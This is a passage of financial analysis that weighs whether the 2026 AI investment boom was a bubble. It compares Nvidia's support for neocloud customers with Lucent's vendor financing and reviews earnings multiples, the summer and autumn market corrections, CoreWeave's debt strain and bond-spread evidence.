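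The results for the September quarter did not settle the matter. Meta reported a 37% fall in operating income, but without a one-off legal charge it would have risen by about 12%, so the fall does not by itself point to unused equipment. Even without the charge, costs would have grown by about 36%, while revenue grew by 26%. Meta's revenue outside advertising was only about $1.5 billion, so any income from renting out computing power was still small. The price Meta eventually gets for that computing power will be the best test. If it has to charge far less than the neoclouds to find customers, other companies probably have a surplus too.

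### AI investment as a share of the economy

Comparisons with earlier booms often use investment as a share of GDP. The published shares are not all measured in the same way.

| Boom | Share of GDP | What the figure appears to measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, United States | 3.6% | Investment in the peak year | Parekh |
| Railroads, United States | 2.2% | Investment in the peak year | Parekh |
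| Internet and telecom, United States | 1.1% | Investment in the peak year | Parekh |
| Fiber, United States | About 1% | Total over about five years, against one year's GDP | ComSoc |
| Railways, United Kingdom, 1840s | Over 7% | Probably investment in the peak year | ComSoc |

The two telecom figures are similar only by coincidence. ComSoc says companies spent over $100 billion on fiber across the whole boom. That was about 1% of a single year's GDP at the time, or about 0.2% a year over five years. Parekh's 1.1% covers a much wider range of internet and telecom investment.

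The AI figure may also include spending that has not happened yet. US GDP is roughly $30 trillion, so 3.6% is almost $1.1 trillion, but the four big companies plan to spend only about 2.5% of GDP. Other builders could account for the difference, or the peak may be a forecast.

AI spending is a larger share of GDP than fiber spending was, partly because chips wear out faster than cable. If GDP stayed constant, spending 3.6% of it each year on equipment that lasts five years would build up to at most 18% of GDP in working equipment, while spending 1.1% a year on cable that lasts 20 years would build up to 22%. The AI share is therefore weak evidence of overbuilding. It is better evidence of how much spending the economy could lose if companies stopped building, since losing 3.6% of GDP is enough to turn slow growth into a recession.

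### How Lucent and Nortel lent to their customers

In supplier financing, a seller lends to its customers, invests in them or guarantees their debts so that they can buy its products. This can make demand look stronger than it is. If a supplier lends a customer 100 to buy equipment that cost 60 to make, it reports a profit of 40 on the sale, though no money has come in. If the customer then fails and repays nothing, the supplier has made no profit and has lost the 60 it spent.

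According to Tunguz's figures for the telecom boom, Lucent, the largest North American maker of telecom equipment, committed $8.1 billion in loans to customers, or 24% of a year's revenue. Nortel, its Canadian rival, extended $3.1 billion, of which $1.4 billion was outstanding, and Cisco promised $2.4 billion. Many of the borrowers were new local telephone companies, 47 of which went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003.

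Lucent had committed $2 billion to WinStar, one of its customers. When WinStar ran short of cash, Lucent refused it a last $90 million. WinStar went bankrupt, and Lucent wrote off $700 million. A supplier that has lent to a failing customer has to either lend more or set off the default itself.

Lucent set aside $3.5 billion for bad loans to customers in 2001 and 2002. Across the industry, suppliers failed to collect between 33% and 80% of what they had lent. At those rates, Nortel would have lost between about $0.5 billion and $1.1 billion of its outstanding loans.

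The loss of sales was far more damaging. Lucent's annual revenue fell from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002. Most of the lost sales had not depended on Lucent's own loans, but as at Cisco and Corning, customers cut their orders when other lenders stopped funding them. Lucent also overstated its revenue by $1.1 billion in 2000, which hid the trouble for a while.

### Nvidia's support for its customers

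Nvidia does less direct lending than Lucent did. It buys shares in its customers, guarantees some of their obligations and promises to buy computing power from them. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* counts up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments and more than $7 billion of investments in AI cloud companies. According to another October article (Parekh, 2026), Nvidia's investment covers the part of a project that lenders won't finance, and its guarantees persuade them to finance the rest.

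In some deals, Nvidia also agrees to buy part of a neocloud's data center capacity in return for a share of revenue above a set level, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Neocloud Deals Link Capacity Purchases to Revenue Sharing* (2026). The neocloud gets a more reliable minimum income, which makes borrowing easier. Nvidia gets a better reward for its risk than Lucent did, because Lucent's loans could at best earn interest.

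Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion for the Ohio campus, where OpenAI will be the tenant, works much like Meta's at Hyperion. Dina (2026) explains in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* that it covers the value of the data centers, not OpenAI's rent. The guarantee takes effect only once the financing, land, power and computing equipment are being put in place, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). In return, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia's equipment at the campus.

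Nvidia's support for customers is larger than Lucent's was, even relative to sales. The $171.5 billion total is about 37% of a year's revenue at the latest quarterly rate, compared with Lucent's 24%. Including all of Nvidia's shareholdings, worth nearly $100 billion, would raise it to about 57%. Tunguz calculated 67% in October 2025, mostly because Nvidia then planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said of that plan, "Most of the money will go back to Nvidia".

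But Nvidia can afford its promises far more easily than Lucent could. Its net income was $64.9 billion in the latest quarter, so it could pay the whole Ohio guarantee out of about five months' profit. Lucent's loan commitments were more than 25 times the cash its operations brought in during 2000. Nvidia also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), and could hold back such payouts if it needed the cash.

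Nvidia's customers are also financially stronger on average. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data center products in the quarter, and most of them can pay from their own profits. The remaining $47.5 billion in sales were to a group that includes neoclouds and other businesses. This group contains the customers Nvidia has to help, and it is also growing fastest, with sales nearly tripling in a year.

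If demand for AI computing dropped, neoclouds would default, and Nvidia would have to pay on its guarantees just as its shares in them lost value and its own sales and profits shrank. The Ohio guarantee, which five months of profit would cover today, might then take years of profit to cover. Wang and Chen describe a related danger, in which companies justify their spending with the demand they expect from customers whose own revenue depends on more AI spending elsewhere.

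As at Lucent, however, lost sales could hurt Nvidia more than its customers' debts could. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, of which $390 billion is for supplies, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier. The products Nvidia sold in the latest quarter cost it about $29 billion to make. At that rate, if the supply commitments are mostly for parts and manufacturing, Nvidia has ordered enough for more than three years. The orders make sense if sales keep growing quickly, but even if sales only stopped growing, Nvidia could be left with many parts for outdated chips.

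## Which stage the AI boom had reached

In July 2026 Brewer put AI late in the euphoria stage, with some profit-taking already under way. If he was right, share prices should have been very high relative to earnings, buyers should have cared little about results, and prices should not have recovered from the next big fall. At an earlier stage, prices would have risen roughly in line with profits and reached new highs after each fall. Much of this would also happen without a bubble, but profits would then keep growing until they justified the prices. Checking that takes years, so the market between June and December 2026 can show whether investors behaved euphorically but not whether AI was a bubble.

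### Share prices and profits

A company's earnings multiple is its market value divided by its yearly profit. It is the usual rough measure of how expensive the company's shares are. The figures below are approximate.

| Company or index | Value ÷ yearly profit |
|---|---|
| Cisco, March 2000 | About 200 |
| Microsoft, end of 1999 | About 65 |
| S&P 500, March 2000 | About 27 |
| Nvidia, October 2026 | At most 26 |
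| Microsoft, mid-July 2026 | Under 20 |
| S&P 500, late June 2026 | About 20 |

Minevich (2026) reports in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* that Nvidia lost nearly $2 trillion, or over 30% of its value, in the six weeks after its record on October 6. These figures imply that the company was worth no more than about $6.7 trillion at the record, or 26 times its yearly profit at the latest quarterly rate, and it was worth less than that in July.

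Microsoft's value had fallen by more than 20% from about $3.6 trillion at the end of 2025. Its multiple is based on operating income for the September quarter, less a fifth for tax. The 2026 figure for the S&P 500 uses a Deutsche Bank forecast of company earnings, given in EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026).

By this measure, the leading AI companies were far less expensive than Cisco had been. Cisco's profits would have had to grow about eightfold to bring its multiple down to Nvidia's.

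The market as a whole looks more expensive when prices are compared with earnings over a longer period. Shiller's measure divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over ten years, so that one very good year doesn't make shares look cheap. It was about 40 in late 2025, a level exceeded only in the dot-com boom, when it peaked at about 44. The booms that crashed in Greenwood and colleagues' study averaged only 25. A more reassuring estimate from late 2025, quoted in Huxiu's *互联网泡沫前，纳指四次大跌都涨回来了* (2026), is that the S&P 500 had run about 27% ahead of company fundamentals since October 2022, compared with 84% at the dot-com peak.

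These measures differ mainly because profits have grown so fast. If the profits last, the ordinary multiple is the better guide, and shares were not very expensive. If the profits are temporary, Shiller's measure is better.

Some of the profit is probably temporary. When a hyperscaler buys $100 of chips, Nvidia records about $75 of gross profit at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over perhaps five years, at $20 a year. The sale therefore adds about $55 to the two companies' combined profit in the first year. If the orders then stop, Nvidia makes no new profit from them, but the buyer still has $20 a year to deduct. A low multiple at the height of a spending boom can therefore be misleading.

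Accounting choices can add to this. Microsoft said in the summer that it would spread the cost of its data centers over 25 years instead of 15, according to *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype* (Subhani, 2026). For a building that cost $100 million, that cuts the yearly deduction from $6.7 million to $4 million. The change may be reasonable for a building, but it raises profit without bringing in cash.

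### Capital Economics' forecast

Two weeks before Brewer's article, the research firm Capital Economics made a much more specific prediction. It said the "equity bubble" was close to bursting, but a final "blow-off phase" would come first. It expected the S&P 500 to end 2026 at 8,250, 12% above its June 26 level, and then fall 21% to 6,500 by the end of 2027. *AI boom may be on its last legs amid stock volatility* (Ma, 2026) reports that the firm's main evidence was recent sharp price moves. South Korea's Kospi index, dominated by two memory chip makers, had set a record and then lost 10% within about a week. One of those companies, SK Hynix, had said it would slow its AI memory business.

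In Greenwood and colleagues' data, rising volatility was also more common in the industry booms that crashed, so it was a sensible thing to look at. The forecast of a last rise has done less well. The S&P 500 climbed until October, but by only about half as much as predicted. It peaked at roughly 7,800, judging by Econbrowser's *Nasdaq Correction* (2026), which puts it 4% below its peak on November 2. By December 4 the index was back at 7,297, slightly below its level when Capital Economics published, and it would have needed to rise 13% in under four weeks to meet the forecast.

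The second half of the prediction is still unresolved. The index would have to fall another 11% to reach 6,500 by the end of 2027, which is plausible. Even then, the decline would be much milder than the S&P 500's loss of nearly half its value from 2000 to 2002.

JPMorgan came closer in the same week of June, though it did not say there was a bubble. It forecast that the S&P 500 would reach 7,800 by year-end, close to the index's peak, and warned that a flash crash in the most crowded shares was highly likely.

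### The July fall and the recovery

Selling that summer was sharpest in the last week of July. Large institutional investors, including hedge funds that had led the rally, sold technology shares at what Subhani calls an unprecedented pace. The Nasdaq lost 3.2% over the month, its worst July in 20 years. On July 29 it was 10% below its June peak, the usual threshold for a correction.

The 3.2% figure covers July alone, whereas the 10% figure is measured from a peak in early June. The Nasdaq 100, which tracks the exchange's largest nonfinancial companies, followed a similar path. According to Huxiu, it closed on July 28 at 9.5% below its June 2 high. Most US shares were rising at the time and the S&P 500 was still close to its record, so investors were mainly selling technology shares rather than shares in general.

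Hedge funds sold near a peak, which fits Kindleberger's remark about insiders who take their profits early. But that was not the final peak. Technology shares recovered in August, and Nvidia reached its record ten weeks after the July low. Anyone who sold in July because they expected panic to come next would have missed that rise.

Investors also didn't reward every AI company that spent heavily, though they probably would have in full euphoria. SpaceX beat analysts' forecasts in its first results as a listed company, but its shares fell because it had spent more than $18 billion on equipment and buildings in the quarter. SK Hynix's shares dropped after its quarterly profit grew about sixfold. Shares of Amazon and Microsoft rose after their results persuaded investors that the spending would be profitable.

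Investors elsewhere were euphoric, though. Shares in the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT rose nearly 500% on July 27, their first day of trading in Shanghai. Subhani notes that CXMT had not yet begun commercial-scale production of the advanced memory that AI data centers need.

### Falls that reversed in the 1990s

The recovery from July does not count for much against a bubble, because the dot-com boom had several recoveries like it. Huxiu used the Federal Reserve's index data to identify four falls in the Nasdaq before 2000, of 13% to 26%, each followed by a new high:

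- In 1996, investors worried about a glut of memory chips and falling prices.
- In early 1997, the network equipment maker 3Com warned about its profits and lost 27% in a day.
- In October 1997, the Asian financial crisis spread to Hong Kong.
- In 1998, Russia defaulted on its debt and the heavily indebted hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed.

The 26% figure for 1998 is too low if one measures the decline to its end. The Nasdaq fell almost 30%, from a close of 2,014 on July 20 to 1,419 on October 8. That was three times the size of the July 2026 decline, and the index still more than tripled over the next year and a half.

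Huxiu's explanation is that none of these falls cut off the money technology customers were spending. In 1998, 14 banks and brokers put $3.6 billion into the hedge fund, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates. In 2000, by contrast, many customers lost their funding. Huxiu thought July 2026 looked like a mixture of the earlier falls, with worries about chip supply, the quality of profits and interest rates all at once.

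This account is plausible, but someone in April 2000 could have made the same comparison and concluded that it was time to buy. Four recoveries out of five falls also don't imply an 80% chance of recovery, because the count stops at the one fall that did not reverse.

International Business Times' *Nasdaq Entered Correction Territory* (2026), a broader review, looked at ten earlier Nasdaq corrections and found that further losses were common in the next month, but the index generally recovered over six months. It has a similar limitation, because it describes the usual correction and doesn't establish whether the 2026 correction was usual.

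### Borrowing from September to November

The debt market changed more than the share market in the early autumn. Worldwide sales of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh. The 80% drop suggests that lenders had pulled back, although June was unusual because Nvidia and SpaceX sold $50 billion of bonds between them. If Parekh's count includes those sales, the rest still fell by about 63%, from $63 billion to $23 billion.

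Some of it probably reflected the borrowers' own timing, since Amazon had reportedly finished its dollar borrowing for the year in July. But buyers had also become choosier. On September 22, Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) described investors as cautious toward AI-related companies but keen to buy the bonds of banks and industrial firms, which suggests they were not avoiding corporate debt in general.

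In October the strain reached the weaker borrowers. CoreWeave's shares lost almost a quarter of their value in a week, and the yield on its bonds due in 2031 passed 16%. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) reported that investors treated the company as an early warning for AI shares generally. CoreWeave had $72 billion in liabilities for running 51 data centers.

Minevich cites a nearly 63% chance that CoreWeave would default within five years. Odds like this usually come from market prices rather than from a study of the company's accounts. A 16% yield is about 11 percentage points more than a government bond paid. If a lender expected to lose 60 cents on the dollar in a default, those 11 points would cover the expected loss only if the chance of default was no more than about 18% a year, or 63% over five years. But part of the 11 points compensates lenders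 for taking the risk, so the true odds are likely to be lower.

Parekh also reports strain in some of the $18 billion of debt for an Oracle data center project in New Mexico. SoftBank's developer, SB Energy, put its share offering on hold. Nebius, another neocloud, had raised perhaps 20% of the roughly $250 billion it needed for its plans.

Opinions differed on what CoreWeave's troubles meant. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, pointed out that for three years people had repeatedly taken signs of weakness as the end of the boom, and the market had gone on to new highs. In *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'*, Ma (2026) quotes him calling CoreWeave's unsecured debt some of the riskiest in the AI boom. He also thought higher interest rates would cast doubt on other speculative projects, but did not know whether rates had reached the breaking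 point. He was right about the false alarms, but investors could have listed similar ones in early 2000, just before the dot-com bubble burst.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said CoreWeave's borrowing was getting cheaper. That is hard to reconcile with a 16% yield, unless he meant its loans secured by chips and contracts. Nvidia also owned shares in CoreWeave, so he was not neutral.

Large companies kept borrowing. Meta disclosed in October that it might raise "hundreds of billions of dollars" over several years, according to Wallstreetcn's *全球投资级企业债利差创一年半新高* (2026). It wanted to raise the money before competitors used up the available funding. SpaceX was seeking $40 billion to buy Nvidia chips. Around the start of November, AI borrowers raised roughly $50 billion in a week, more than twice September's total.

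That week makes it hard to argue that lenders had stopped funding AI. It was less clearly a sign of health, because companies that expect money to get scarcer have reason to borrow early. Travis King, a bond manager at Voya, told Bloomberg that good results from technology companies might only mean they would spend more. Shareholders would normally welcome good results, but bondholders get no share of the extra profit and may end up competing with more debt.

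### The autumn sell-off

On November 2 the Nasdaq 100 closed more than 10% below its October peak, its third fall of that size in 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026). An index of chip companies had dropped 7.2% on the previous trading day.

Politics and a scandal then made the fall harder to interpret. *Markets plunge* (Almazora, 2026) links a steep drop on November 5 to fears that Democratic gains in the midterms would slow data center construction. Slower construction would hurt chip makers, but it would also make a glut less likely, which could benefit owners of finished data centers.

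On November 12, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigned amid revelations about Nvidia chips that had ended up in China. The shares fell 13%, and the company had lost about $800 billion of value that week, according to AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026). By November 20 the shares were down more than 29% from the end of October, even though Nvidia had just reported strong results (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending*, 2026). Nvidia later reinstated Huang. It is impossible to tell how much of the fall came from doubts about AI, but a good part clearly had to do with Nvidia itself.

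Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, which showed that the market for new technology shares was still open to an AI developer with an operating loss and enormous spending commitments. In 2000 that market dried up within months of the peak. Anthropic's shares were volatile, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) reports that they rose nearly 16% on November 30 alone. A jump that large fits euphoria better than panic.

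On November 27, Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 was on track for its worst November since 2008. The index finished the month down about 2.6%, a smaller loss than had seemed likely.

Bad news about demand followed. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. On December 4 the Nasdaq fell 2.4% to 24,187 and the S&P 500 fell 1.5%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Nvidia, which was expected to miss a deadline for filing its quarterly report, lost 7.8%. CoreWeave was down 12% an hour before the close. But at that point, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), more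 S&P 500 stocks were rising than falling, much as in July.

### Three explanations for the same events

By December, people could fit nearly everything that had happened into any of three accounts.

| Event | A bubble near its end | Tighter lending to weak borrowers | A normal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI debt sales drop by September | Lenders are starting to leave | Lenders are choosing more carefully | A pause after a huge June |
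| CoreWeave's bonds yield 16% | The first of many failures | One company owes too much | A scare like earlier ones |
| Borrowers raise $50 billion in a week | A rush for cash before it runs out | Strong companies can still borrow | Business as usual |
| Nvidia loses over 30% | Investors doubt that AI will pay | Little to do with lending | Trouble at one company |
| OpenAI's revenue stops growing | Demand is failing | A danger to Oracle, which relies on OpenAI | Customers are choosing other models |

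The bond market gives the best evidence for choosing between them. EconoTimes reports that spreads on bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the junk scale, passed 12 percentage points in late November. The gap between their spreads and those of the wider junk market was the largest on record. Investment-grade spreads had risen only 0.11 points while the S&P 500 fell nearly 10%, and they were still narrower than they had been for about three-quarters of the time since the 2008 crisis. AI borrowers were offering 0.18 to 0.20 points of extra yield on new bonds, about what Amazon had paid in July.

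This pattern supports the view that lenders had turned only against weak borrowers. But the CCC figures cover every industry, and interest rates had risen partly because of inflation and the war with Iran, so AI was only part of the cause. Calm in the investment-grade bond market is also weak reassurance, because WorldCom's bondholders lost money on bonds that had been rated investment grade.

A normal correction explains the share prices well enough, but it doesn't explain why bond buyers treated AI companies so differently from banks and manufacturers. The case that a bubble was near its end would be much stronger if OpenAI's revenue stayed flat and other AI developers' revenue stopped growing too. But Anthropic's revenue was still growing quickly in the September quarter, so OpenAI may simply have been losing customers to its rivals.

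None of Brewer's stages describes the whole industry in December. Kindleberger's distress stage, which the popular list leaves out, fits CoreWeave and some data center developers, since investors openly doubted whether they could repay their debts. The large companies were somewhere between euphoria and profit-taking, if they were in a bubble at all. The stage Brewer chose reasonably described the mood in parts of the market in July, but the biggest companies' shares were not priced as though buyers had stopped caring about profits.

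### Whether there had been a panic

In a panic, shares outside technology would fall along with AI shares, Microsoft or Alphabet would be unable to sell bonds at a price they could accept, and spreads would soar across the junk bond market. In October 2002, the average junk bond yielded over 10 percentage points more than Treasuries. On October 20, 2026, junk bonds yielded 8.21%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. High-Yield Bond Yield Gap Widens 39 Basis Points Since 2025* (2026). That was a little over 3 points more than Treasuries.

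No panic had occurred by December 4. There had been days of heavy selling, which may have felt like a panic to CoreWeave's bondholders, but the selling had not spread to the rest of the market. S&P Global Ratings predicted a gentler change that day, saying investors would probably demand higher returns for taking risk in 2027.

A bubble can also deflate slowly, as when railway shares kept falling after the panic of the 1840s had passed. Huxiu lists five signs of a lasting downturn, which are more useful for judging the AI boom's stage than the size of any single fall in share prices.

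| Sign | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Several cloud companies cut spending for two quarters or more because AI revenue or use disappoints | No. Amazon and Alphabet were still increasing theirs |
| Prices for computing power and the use of chips fall together | No. Computing power was scarce in the September quarter |
| Orders, inventories and customer payments all worsen | Mixed. Alphabet's inventory and unpaid bills grew, but Nvidia's sales doubled |
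| Customers that rely on outside money default or stop expanding | Partly. Financing had become difficult for some, without a major default |
| Falling share prices reduce real demand | Not clearly |

The fourth sign is the one to watch, especially at Oracle. Oracle's shares fell to their lowest in more than three years on December 4. OpenAI had promised to pay it roughly $60 billion a year, which was more than OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of November. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle could lose its investment-grade rating, and many funds might have to sell its bonds at the same time.
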